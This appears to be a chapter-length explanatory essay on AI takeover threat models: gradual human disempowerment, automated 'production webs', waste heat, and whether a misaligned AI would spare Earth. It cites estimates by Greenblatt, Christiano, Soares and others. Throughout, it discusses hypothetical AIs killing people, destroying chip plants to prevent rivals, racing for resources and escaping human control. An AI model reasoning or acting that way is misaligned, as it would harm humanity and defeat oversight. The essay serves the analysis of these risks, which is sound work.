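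A human threat to destroy chip plants would be more believable. People lived without advanced chips until recently and could keep using existing ones for years, while an AI that lost the plants would lose its only way to replace its hardware. Of the assets both sides value, chip plants are therefore the most likely deliberate target. The threat would stop working once the AI could make computers another way.

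## Could infrastructure survive a gradual takeoff but stop serving people?

People could lose the use of power stations, farms and water systems if the businesses and governments that run them stopped needing people. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) explain in *Gradual Disempowerment* how this might happen even if no AI tried to seize power.

Economies and governments give people much of what they want partly because people deliberately push for it when they vote, strike, boycott companies and choose what to buy. But Kulveit and colleagues think it matters more that economies and governments have never been able to function without people. Workers receive about 60% of US output as pay, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of output, so companies mostly sell to people who earn their money at other companies. Governments need people to pay taxes, fight and run offices, and soldiers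 who dislike an order can refuse it.

AI could end this dependence one job at a time. A company that insisted on human managers would lose business to faster rivals. As wages shrank, people would have less to spend, and companies would have less reason to make things for them. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies would lose little by neglecting its citizens, and automated police wouldn't refuse orders. Companies could also use their growing profits to lobby for rules that let them automate more. This could all happen even if each AI did exactly what its owner asked.

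Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable or even get richer, but have less and less control over the economy. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in a wealthy economy, because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, or because companies stop maintaining supply chains that only people need. Since AI would do mental work at little cost, entertainment might stay abundant while food and heating became unaffordable.

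Dependence on machines alone doesn't amount to either outcome. People already rely on power grids that few of them understand, but they can still replace the officials who regulate the grids. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) therefore counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have also lost every realistic way to regain their influence.

### Bidding against machines

Suppose a data centre rents out a GPU for $2 an hour, and the GPU and its cooling use 1.2 kilowatt-hours in that time. If electricity rose from 10 cents a kilowatt-hour to $1, the data centre would pay $1.20 for that electricity instead of 12 cents, and would probably keep running. The bill for an American household that uses 30 kilowatt-hours a day would rise from $3 a day to $30.

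Prices like that would make new power stations extremely profitable, so prices should fall again once enough stations were built. If demand kept doubling, though, supply might not catch up for years.

Local networks could decline even while the national supply grew. A town's cables cost about the same to maintain however much electricity they carry. If that cost is $10 million a year and 10,000 households share it, each pays $1,000. If 4,000 households move away or can no longer afford a connection, the rest pay $1,667, and some of them may then leave too. A nearby data centre with its own power supply wouldn't be affected.

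People near a coast should at least have enough to drink, because desalinating a cubic metre of seawater takes only 3 to 4 kilowatt-hours. Even with electricity at $1 per kilowatt-hour, one person's drinking water would cost about a cent a day. Farming needs far more water, roughly 1,000 cubic metres for a tonne of wheat. If a farm lost its river to a chip plant, replacing that water would take about $3,500 worth of electricity per tonne, and a tonne of wheat sells for a few hundred dollars.

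Land is even harder to replace. American cropland rents for about $160 an acre a year, and solar developers often offer several times as much. They have taken little farmland so far because panels cover a small area. If electricity demand kept growing, developers could outbid farmers for one field after another until food became expensive enough for farming to compete.

People without money could starve long before that, even with food on sale nearby. In Bengal in 1943, wartime spending helped push the price of rice far beyond what many rural labourers could pay, and two to three million people died. The economist Amartya Sen argued that Bengal had almost as much food as in earlier years, although other scholars place more blame on a poor harvest.

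### Companies that trade with one another

The AI researcher Andrew Critch described an economy that stops serving people in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). In his scenario, companies buy software that recommends more profitable decisions, and managers find that it can do nearly all of their work. Companies that don't automate fall behind. The most automated firms in materials, property, construction and utilities increasingly trade with one another. Manufacturers join them, using robots that can build almost anything given materials, a site and electricity. Eventually these companies form a "production web" that needs nothing from anyone outside it.

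People seem to benefit at first. Workers leave with generous retirement packages, and the companies sell plenty of cheap goods. This makes it hard to bring a legal case against the companies, because the test in American competition law is whether consumers are worse off. In one version of the story, governments demand detailed reports on how the companies benefit society, but countries with looser rules attract the companies and boom, so stricter countries either relax their rules or fall behind.

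By the time everyone agrees that the companies' aims conflict with human survival, people depend on the companies for basic needs, and the companies can defend their facilities. Shutting them down would mean a civil war. The companies no longer need to please anyone, and they gradually use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

Critch tells the story with managers automated first, then with engineers automated first. Both versions end the same way because competition drives them, so he doubts that fixing or closing any one company would help. In 2024, as Kulveit and colleagues report, his personal guess was a 50% chance that people would gradually cede control to AI and die out as a result. He also guessed that this would most likely begin in the 2030s, with the last people dying in the 2040s.

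The oxygen is the least convincing part, because the atmosphere holds so much that burning all known fossil fuel reserves would use up well under 1% of it. Farmland and fresh water would run short far sooner.

Competition alone also seems too weak to produce this outcome. After output doubles ten times, everything people consume today would be less than 0.1% of it. A company that paid a tax of that size to keep everyone at today's living standard would hardly fall behind one that didn't. Critch's scenario therefore depends on companies whose aims nobody controls and on governments too weak to collect a small tax. His argument is stronger for land, because a wheat field takes up as much ground in a rich economy as in a poor one.

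### Waste heat

Even if an economy took none of people's land or money, its heat could still harm them. Nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat. People now use about 20 terawatts (trillion watts), while the Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. Energy use would equal 1 per cent of that sunlight if it grew 60-fold, which would take about six doublings.

The Earth's surface is 5.1 × 10¹⁴ square metres, so the heat per square metre would be

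(1.2 × 10¹⁵ W)/(5.1 × 10¹⁴ m²) ≈ 2.4 W/m²

The carbon dioxide that people have added to the air now traps about as much heat, roughly 2.3 watts per square metre. All the long-lived greenhouse gases together trap about 3.5. The waste heat would add to that.

The table assumes that the planet eventually warms by 1°C for every 1.2 watts per square metre, which is close to climate scientists' central estimate. The estimate becomes less reliable as the warming gets larger.

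| Doublings of energy use | Terawatts | Watts per square metre | Eventual warming from waste heat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0.04 | 0.03°C |
| 6 | 1,280 | 2.5 | 2°C |
| 7 | 2,560 | 5 | 4°C |
| 8 | 5,120 | 10 | 8°C |

If energy use grew as fast as Binder's automated economy, where the first doubling is slow and later ones take a little over two years each, the sixth doubling would come after about 15 years and the eighth less than five years after that.

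The calculation applies to energy that would not otherwise have reached the surface as heat, or not for a very long time. That includes coal, oil, gas, nuclear fission, fusion, most geothermal power, and solar power beamed down by satellites. Wind turbines and dams add almost no heat, because the energy in wind and rivers turns into heat anyway.

A solar panel on the ground adds heat only if it absorbs more sunlight than the surface it covers. Over dark forest or sea, the difference is small. Bright desert sand might reflect 40% of sunlight and a panel only 10%, so the panel absorbs an extra 30% of the sunlight and turns perhaps 20% of the total into electricity. It therefore adds 1.5 units of heat for each unit of electricity, compared with about three for a nuclear power station.

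But solar power needs much more land than nuclear power. Nuclear reactors that gave off 1,200 terawatts of heat would generate about 400 terawatts of electricity. Solar panels with the same output would cover about 11 million square kilometres, slightly more than the area of Europe.

Machines would cope with a hotter planet better than people would, because a chip plant can add chillers but a farmer can't cool a wheat field. Since one company's heat makes almost no difference to the climate, no company gains by cutting its energy use on its own. Governments could tax the heat, offset it by reflecting about 1% more sunlight for as long as the industry kept running, or push industry into space. Each would require authority over every large producer, which governments in Critch's scenario have lost.

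### Living off what people own

Kulveit's critics reply that people would own the machines. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes from 2025, makes this reply in the most detail. It argues that if AIs earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AIs do earn wages, competition among easily copied AIs might push those wages down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax more than half of what remained. People could also have AIs invest on their behalf.

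On this view, the real dangers are that a few people will own almost everything or that AIs will be misaligned. The same notes include a guess that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely.

Concentrated ownership would be bad for anyone who pays an electricity bill. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) expect full automation to make inequality grow indefinitely, as the descendants of the most patient and sophisticated investors own more and more. According to Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), Trammell and Patel see a worldwide progressive tax on capital as essentially the only way to prevent this.

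Poorer households could be worse off well before full automation. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) models a case in which automation raises total consumption by 18% and the capital stock by 63%, but low-skilled households with little wealth consume less than they would have without automation.

Even people who own shares might not keep up. Replying to the notes, Kulveit argued that it is hard to own a share of everything in an economy changing so quickly. According to another reply, most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI.

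Suppose people own everything at first, and their wealth grows by a fraction *f* each time the whole economy doubles. The fraction is below 1 because people spend some of their income, miss some good investments and lose some property to AIs or AI-run companies. After ten doublings, their wealth has grown by a factor of (1 + *f*)¹⁰, and they own ((1 + *f*)/2)¹⁰ of the total.

| Growth of people's wealth per doubling, *f* | Their wealth after ten doublings | Their share of all wealth |
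|---|---|---|
| 99% | 970 times today's | 95% |
| 90% | 610 times today's | 60% |
| 50% | 58 times today's | 6% |

In the bottom row, people have lost control of the economy but can buy 58 times as many manufactured goods as before, if the prices of those goods stay the same. If the price of land rises in step with total wealth, however, they can afford only 6% as much land as before. A family that already owns its farm can keep it, unless property taxes rise with the land's value and force a sale.

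Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy as a warning. At the start of the industrial revolution, landowners held most of the country's capital and dominated Parliament. But their wealth was in farmland, while the fastest growth was in factories and railways, whose owners could start small and reinvest their profits for decades. From the 1870s, cheap American grain also pushed down farm rents.

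The aristocracy took more than a century to lose its power, though, and many families stayed rich. The Grosvenors owned the fields that became Mayfair and Belgravia, and they are still among the wealthiest families in Britain. So the precedent is much better evidence for relative than for absolute disempowerment. People who own nothing can also take little comfort from it, since most of the tenants on those estates had no land to sell when London expanded.

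### Who would protect people's property?

Land titles and shares are useful only if somebody enforces them. Some critics of the disempowerment thesis expect AIs to support property law out of self-interest, because an AI that helped rob people would make it easier for other AIs to rob it. This is plausible if many AIs of similar strength own property. But groups have often respected property among themselves while taking it from outsiders. American courts upheld settlers' titles to land that the government had taken from Native nations, and taking that land did not make settlers' property less secure.

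*How to Count AIs* (2026) defends a legal form for AI-run companies. In response to the objection that this could disempower people, it proposes government redistribution, perhaps concentrated on those who lose their jobs to automation, and political safeguards against other losses of power.

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that governments would keep serving people's interests. Rentier states, which get their revenue from oil or similar sources instead of taxing their citizens, tend to be less responsive to what citizens want. If a government taxed AI to support everyone, people would depend on the government far more than it depended on them.

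Norway is a partial counterexample. It has had large oil revenues for about half a century and has remained thoroughly democratic, probably because it was already a democracy when it found the oil. But Norwegians still staff the police and the army, and most adults work and pay taxes. No democracy has yet had to survive without relying on its citizens for either security forces or taxes.

A basic income might not solve the problem either. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) points out that the payments would have to rise with total income from capital, and that owners of capital would have reason to lobby for smaller increases. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests giving everyone money to invest and letting them spend only the returns each year. Their income then wouldn't depend on an annual budget vote, but the government would still have to protect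 their accounts.

Kulveit also doubts that formal power guarantees real power. Britain's tax authority still collects revenue in the King's name, but the King has little say in how the government spends it. One reader objected that British kings didn't lose their power quietly. Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I and later overthrew James II, which looks more like a violent AI takeover than a gradual drift. The objection is fair for the seventeenth century, but later kings mostly gave up their remaining powers peacefully.

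Voters could also reserve electricity, water and land for people directly, so that nobody had to outbid a data centre for them. Texas's pause on new connections shows that officials can still delay a very profitable industry. Homes use about a quarter of the world's electricity, but after six doublings of supply the same amount would be less than half a percent, so guaranteeing it would become a small sacrifice. Protecting all farms and pastures would be a much larger one, because they cover more than a third of the world's land. Kulveit and colleagues worry that countries that made such sacrifices would fall behind those that didn't.

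Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises gradual scenarios for treating people as onlookers. Technological upheaval has often provoked organised resistance. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers smashed threshing machines in the 1830s. Writers have already gone on strike over AI, and other opponents have tried to sabotage its training data. Jedlička expects people whose livelihoods depend on AI to clash politically with those it has displaced. He also expects countries to diverge, since the European Union, for example, protects workers more strongly than the United States. He therefore thinks a single worldwide slide into disempowerment is unlikely.

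He is right that a smooth decline with no opposition would be strange. But the machine-breakers lost, partly because the government sent thousands of soldiers against them. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI surveillance and automated police to make later revolts even harder. Resistance would be most likely to succeed while governments still needed human soldiers and companies still needed human workers.

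### Arnold's smooth takeoff

Raymond Arnold, who helps to run the forum LessWrong, makes much more hopeful assumptions in *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades*. He assumes that superintelligent AIs are fairly nice, that people learn a lot from experiments on weaker systems, and that good defences stop any AI that tries to improve itself out of control. The new economy in his scenario starts with some form of property rights, and the Earth is a protected zone. However, nobody has fully solved alignment, and no single authority controls the world.

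Arnold still guesses that most biological humans would die or die out within 10 to 80 years, though he considers 80 very unrealistic. He allows for variations in which people have to upload their minds to computers or flee into space. He isn't confident in the argument, but he hasn't found a convincing reply to it.

His reasoning is evolutionary. Digital minds can copy and modify themselves, and at least a few will probably try to gather as many resources as they can. Their descendants will do the same, so each generation will contain more AIs like them. They may also think hundreds or thousands of times faster than people, which would fit many generations into a year. While the solar system has plenty of unclaimed matter, they lose little by leaving the Earth alone. Once other AIs have claimed the rest, they have much more reason to take the Earth.

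Arnold felt a mild version of this temptation in Factorio, a video game in which players build factories on an alien planet. He tried not to harm the native creatures, but the only oil he could find at first lay under one of their colonies, so he spent a long time looking for more until he found it elsewhere. Later, natives near one of his iron mines kept attacking him, and he noticed how easily he could wipe out their small encampment and justify it to himself.

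His earlier post, *Factorio, Accelerando, Empathizing with Empires and Moderate Takeoffs*, allowed perhaps a few centuries for the same process. It took the stages from Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando*, where posthumans at first leave the Earth alone. After a couple of decades, they move its surface elsewhere, so that the inhabitants can keep something like their home, and build computers from its core. A decade or two later, they apologize and take the rest.

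AIs that cared about people might foresee all this and agree on permanent safeguards. Arnold thinks they probably could, but they would have to do it while they were still more powerful than the fast-spreading AIs. One commenter would rather deal with problems as they arise, arguing that someone who saw an early steam engine in 1712 could not have planned for everything that followed, and that trying to might have made things worse.

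The weakest step in his argument is the claim that AIs would evolve like living things. Evolution needs copying errors or deliberate changes that later generations inherit. A computer can check a copy bit by bit, so an AI that wanted its successors to share its goals could preserve those goals far more reliably than an animal can. But the rest of his argument would work even if only some AIs were careless about copying their goals or wanted to spread from the start.

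If industry keeps growing, his dates are less extreme than they sound. If energy use kept growing at the rate used for waste heat, in about 30 years it would equal all the sunlight the Earth absorbs. Long before then, industry would either stop growing, move most of its work off the planet, or make the planet too hot for people.

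## Would an AI that no longer needed human infrastructure leave it standing?

An AI with its own mines, power supply and chip plants would no longer need human infrastructure. It might reach that point through decades of automation or a few months of molecular manufacturing. Either way, the keep-or-scrap rule would no longer protect most of what people have built. The fate of a town would then depend on whether the AI had another use for the site and whether it cared about the people who lived there.

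### An AI that doesn't care

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that an AI completely indifferent to people would kill them because they and their surroundings contain usable matter and energy. The AI could also mine asteroids, but it would still have reason to burn a forest as long as the forest yielded more energy than the AI spent collecting it.

Soares recalls, without having checked for years, that burning a square metre of living things releases about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same area. On land, that is about right. All life on Earth has a dry mass of roughly 1.1 trillion tonnes, most of it in land plants, and burning it would release about 20 megajoules per kilogram. Spread over the continents, that energy equals about nine days of sunlight. An AI that had already covered the land with solar panels would therefore get a one-time gain equal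 to at most a few weeks of the panels' output.

Soares's other reason is that people who had built one superintelligence could build another, which might seriously threaten the first. He thinks killing people would be easier than watching all of them closely enough to stop them. A participant in the discussion replies that several superintelligent guards for each person would use few resources compared with feeding that person.

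Fear of a rival would also give an AI a much stronger reason to destroy some infrastructure than the rest. People could use surviving chip plants and data centres to build another AI, but farmland wouldn't help them train one. An AI that no longer needed those plants and data centres would therefore have a good reason to demolish them, even if it left everything else alone.

### The price of a habitable Earth

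The Sun shines in all directions, and the Earth catches very little of its light. A planet of radius *R* blocks a disc of area π*R*². At a distance *d* from the Sun, the light has spread over a sphere of area 4π*d*². The Earth's share is therefore

π*R*²/(4π*d*²) = ¼(6.4 × 10⁶ m/1.5 × 10¹¹ m)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

or about 4.5 ten-billionths. An AI might eventually surround the Sun with solar collectors, an arrangement called a Dyson sphere, and it could leave a gap for the Earth at that price. Keeping people alive would take even less. Yudkowsky and Soares, in *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, put the needs of 8 billion human bodies at 800 gigawatts.

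| What the AI would keep supplied | Terawatts | Share of the Sun's output |
|---|---|---|
| The bodies of 8 billion people | 0.8 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Everything people now power | 20 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| The whole Earth, with its present sunlight | 170,000 | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

These shares apply only once the AI has harnessed the whole Sun. At first, its factories would be on the Earth, and it could collect little sunlight beyond what falls there. The Earth would also be its nearest source of metal and carbon. A commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* thinks it could matter a great deal whether the AI started building a Dyson sphere with material from the Earth or had to begin with the Moon and then Mercury.

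Farms, pastures and cities cover about a tenth of the Earth's surface, land and ocean combined. If an AI using the entire surface needed a year to build its first factories in space, leaving that tenth to people would add about six weeks.

Waste heat would restrict the AI more, since about 1,200 terawatts of it would eventually warm the planet by 2°C. Lifting a kilogram off the Earth for good takes at least 63 megajoules, so with a twentieth of that power the AI could still launch about 30 billion tonnes a year, some fifteen times the world's annual steel production. Its industry could then grow elsewhere, although the Moon has very little carbon, so machines there would need a different design or supplies from the Earth.

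Christiano, replying to Soares, guesses that keeping the Earth livable would delay an AI by something closer to a month than a year. Galaxies are always drifting out of reach as the universe expands, so even a month has a price. A probe leaving today at almost the speed of light could eventually reach galaxies that are now about 16.5 billion light-years away, and each year of delay brings that limit about one light-year closer. Volume depends on the cube of distance, so a year's delay forfeits

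3/(16.5 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰

of everything within reach. A month forfeits about 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹, which is inside Christiano's range of one part in a billion to one in a trillion.

In absolute terms, the loss from delay is enormous. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI on LessWrong, counts about 4 billion reachable galaxies in *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*. If each has 100 billion stars, a month's delay would put 6 billion stars out of reach. A commenter on *On Eating the Sun* estimates that a two-year delay would lose 200 galaxies, but that seems to include galaxies nobody could reach anyway. Using Nesov's count, two years would lose one or two.

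### Patience and rivals

Only a very patient AI would lose little from the delay. If an AI valued everything 5% less for each year it had to wait, a month's delay would take away about 0.4% of what it hoped to gain, nearly 300 million times the share of galaxies lost to the delay. An impatient AI would also care more about the planet under its factories than about distant galaxies, which would give it a second reason to strip the Earth quickly.

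Competition could make even a patient AI hurry. Suppose two AIs are the same size and one pauses for 30 days to protect people. If their industries double every year, the one that paused ends up about 6% behind. If they double every three days, it ends up about a thousandth the size of its rival. If both AIs agreed to pause, neither would fall behind the other.

This is why Christiano thinks conflict between AIs is the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. A few days' head start hardly changes how much AIs can gain in total, but it can determine which AI gets it. Soares doesn't expect long fights over resources, because he thinks one AI could gain a decisive advantage quickly. If he is right, the winner could wait for people to get out of the way, but it would still need a reason to do so.

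### A reason to pay

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky compares the share of the Sun's light that reaches Earth, about 4.5 ten-billionths, to the same share of a billionaire's wealth. Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, had about $170 billion, so that share would be $77. He could easily spare it, but he won't send it to you just because he is rich. Similarly, an AI would not leave a gap in its solar collectors to let sunlight reach Earth unless it cared about something there.

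Readers replied that Arnault has given about $100 million to charity and would probably pay $77 to save a harmless alien species. That is plausible, because people often spend small amounts on strangers and animals. But Yudkowsky claims only that someone who could easily give something up still needs a motive to do so. The readers assume that the AI is somewhat like Arnault, and therefore that it has such a motive.

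Christiano does think a slight motive is plausible. An AI's preferences would probably be messy, and people would have created, trained and dealt with it before it took power. Humanity would spend far more than a trillionth of its resources, or about $100 a year, on saving a landscape or respecting gods that most people don't believe in. He sees no good reason to be confident that an AI wouldn't care even that much.

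Whether an AI's slight concern for humans would protect them depends on the kind of concern. Suppose you value a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents. If they cost the same, you'll spend your whole fruit budget on peaches rather than 1% of it on apples. A commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* argues that an AI might similarly prefer a living Earth to a dead one but prefer another galaxy to both. Ryan Greenblatt, the AI safety researcher who wrote the notes, answers that he means a willingness to give up a billionth of one's resources, however rich one becomes. Most people have something like this, since they wouldn't kill everyone on a planet to gain a galaxy. An AI could have it too, though training could easily produce the kind of concern that would trade Earth for a galaxy.

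Ordinary trade probably wouldn't protect people either. Under the law of comparative advantage, two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. But as Yudkowsky points out, the weaker country's work may still be worth less than its land. Horses could still pull carts, but as their work became worth less than their feed, the number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million in the 1910s to about 3 million by 1960.

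More exotic bargains might work better. An AI might someday meet aliens who would pay for living humans. People might also run simulations in which an AI wrongly believes it has won, and reward it for kindness, so an AI that really had won could never be sure it wasn't being tested. Soares finds such arguments implausible, though he grants that an AI might store copies of human brains and sell them to aliens.

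Another reply to Yudkowsky weighs gains and losses on a smaller scale. People would fight an AI that tried to take them apart, other AIs might distrust it afterwards, and it could get nearly identical atoms from rocks. A rational AI might therefore decide that even an easy attack wasn't worth making. This is a strong argument against the idea that an AI would hunt people for their atoms, but it is less reassuring for someone whose farm stands on land the AI wants, or whose summers are becoming too hot to survive.

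### Greenblatt's estimates

Greenblatt guesses that a takeover by misaligned AIs would kill about half of all people on average and carry about a 25% chance of human extinction. People might die because killing them helped the AIs gain or keep power, because industry made the Earth uninhabitable, or because the AIs wanted them dead or altered beyond recognition.

For industrial growth, he puts the chance that an AI has at least a slight motive to keep people alive at 85%. He gives a 20% chance that such a motive wouldn't be enough, for example because the AI was impatient, caught in a race, or never got around to something so minor. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.8 gives about a 70% chance that the AI has a slight motive and that it is enough. He then raises the odds of survival somewhat, because an AI might care much more about people or might not want rapid growth at all.

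| Cause | Chance of extinction | Deaths more broadly |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial growth | 15% | 25% chance that a high fraction of people die |
| An active wish to kill or alter people | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |
| The takeover itself, if industry doesn't kill everyone | 5% | About 25% of people on average |

The chances of extinction add up to roughly 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die, so the average death toll across all cases is about half of all people.

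He calls these low-effort notes on a very speculative subject and doesn't think moderate changes in the numbers should alter what people do about AI. During the discussion he became less optimistic and raised his estimate of the chance that industrial growth kills more than half of humanity to about 35%. The result depends heavily on the first guess, an 85% chance of slight concern. If that were 40%, the chance that such concern exists and is enough would fall from about 70% to about 30%.

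Christiano's figures are close to Greenblatt's original ones. Christiano thinks a takeover is reasonably likely to involve billions of deaths, but puts the chance nearer to 50% than to 99%. In a reply to Greenblatt, John Clark Levin doubts that an AI would kill about half of humanity. He argues that people who saw the oceans starting to boil would fight desperately, so either they would stop the AI early or it would have to eliminate them as a threat. He expects an AI takeover to kill about 89% of people on average.

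Levin's argument is weaker if the AI already has complete control, because it might then move people out of the way or ignore their resistance, just as a road builder doesn't have to kill protesters. But the argument is still a good reason to doubt that people would let industry ruin their farms without resisting.

### Alive but powerless

Nesov thinks humanity will more likely lose its power permanently than die out. People usually drive species to extinction when preserving them is expensive or inconvenient, and treat animals cruelly when they profit from it, as on factory farms. A mature superintelligence would have no use for people, so it would have no reason to exploit them. It could also protect them with very few of its resources, and would have the skill to make their lives good with whatever it allowed them.

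People would lose almost everything beyond that allowance. They might live comfortably around one star while AIs took the other galaxies, and they could never acquire enough matter to become the AIs' equals.

Nesov accepts that this requires AIs to care slightly about humanity. He hopes that training on human writing will give them at least the concern people might feel for a civilisation of intelligent octopuses. One critic answers that people are a poor model, given how they have treated indigenous populations and other species. Another worries that early on, an impatient AI might convert the living world into computers before it had any way to save the people.

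Nesov's case is weakest for the early period. An AI that controlled the whole Sun could protect people with a tiny share of its resources, but it would first have to leave them alive while it was still building on the Earth. Nesov suggests that it might digitise everyone first and restore them later, when there was more room. Every city could be gone by then.

### People without cities, and cities without people

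People need food, air, water and shelter to live, but not any particular town. Greenblatt notes that an AI with only a slight wish to keep people alive might boil the oceans and keep people in shelters. For 8 billion people, homes with 50 square metres per person, stacked ten storeys high, would cover about 40,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Switzerland. Feeding people would be harder. If lamps and crops turned 1% of electricity into food energy, the shelters would need 80 terawatts, four times the power people use today for all purposes. That is a lot of power for a young industry on Earth, but only about 2 × 10⁻¹³ of the Sun's output.

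Such shelters would need none of today's roads, power stations or farms. Once everyone was inside, the AI would no longer have to limit its waste heat or avoid covering farmland. Greenblatt estimates that preserving the Earth would take more resources than keeping human bodies alive, and that keeping only digital copies of people might take the least. He counts people as survivors if they consent to becoming software, so in some of the futures where humanity survives, nobody lives in a building.

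An AI that spared people to sell them might still not keep their cities. Some buyers might want free people in a working civilisation, while others might accept a frozen copy. A digital archive could serve several kinds of buyer, and the AI could rebuild a city from the archive if somebody offered to pay.

Infrastructure could outlast people if an AI killed them with a disease because it feared them, then did most of its building in space. Pripyat, the town next to the Chernobyl nuclear plant, has been empty since 1986. Its roofs leak and trees grow through the pavements, but most of its blocks of flats are still standing. Cities everywhere might last for decades like that, unless the AI's solar collectors spread across the Earth.

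Even people who kept their cities might not be able to run them. After a long period of automation, they might depend on AI-run factories for transformers and pumps, and those factories would stop supplying them if the AI left. If it had also destroyed the chip plants to prevent a rival AI, people couldn't replace the electronics in their power stations. They could eventually go back to older designs, since the grids of the 1950s worked without microchips, but they would have to survive the first winter before then.

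To keep human life going in its present form, an AI would have to maintain the infrastructure or help people do so. That would require it to care about how people want to live, not only whether the species survives. Yudkowsky and Soares warn in *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy* that an AI fond of humans might still change them to suit its own tastes, for instance by removing loneliness or music. It could treat their cities the same way, keeping a cathedral but clearing the housing estate beside it.

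### When people decide

If people still directed the AI, they could protect places they were attached to, even those with no economic value. A commenter on *On Eating the Sun* argues that a majority would never vote to bulldoze Earth and lose their bodies, and probably wouldn't vote to dismantle the Sun within a few years either. People could build industry around other stars, or take a thousandth of the Sun's matter, without anyone on Earth noticing much difference.

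Another commenter thinks that even a short delay wastes too much, and that people could live under an artificial sun that looked the same. A third adds that majorities have often opposed changes that turned out well. But few voters would give up their homes so that somebody could reach one more galaxy billions of years from now. A patient electorate would find it easy to spare the Earth, unless a rival country or AI was racing ahead.

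People have protected buildings from profitable redevelopment. New York's Pennsylvania Station was demolished in the 1960s to make room for offices and an arena. The outcry helped bring about a landmarks law in 1965, which the city later used to stop the owners of Grand Central Terminal from building an office tower on top of it. The tower would have made the site far more valuable, but enough New Yorkers wanted to keep the station as it was.

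Humans in control wouldn't preserve everything, though. With cheap robot labour, they would probably keep Grand Central but tear down coal plants, motorways and damp flats. An ugly power station might therefore stand longer if an AI killed its owners and left for space than if they stayed in charge and demolished it within ten years.
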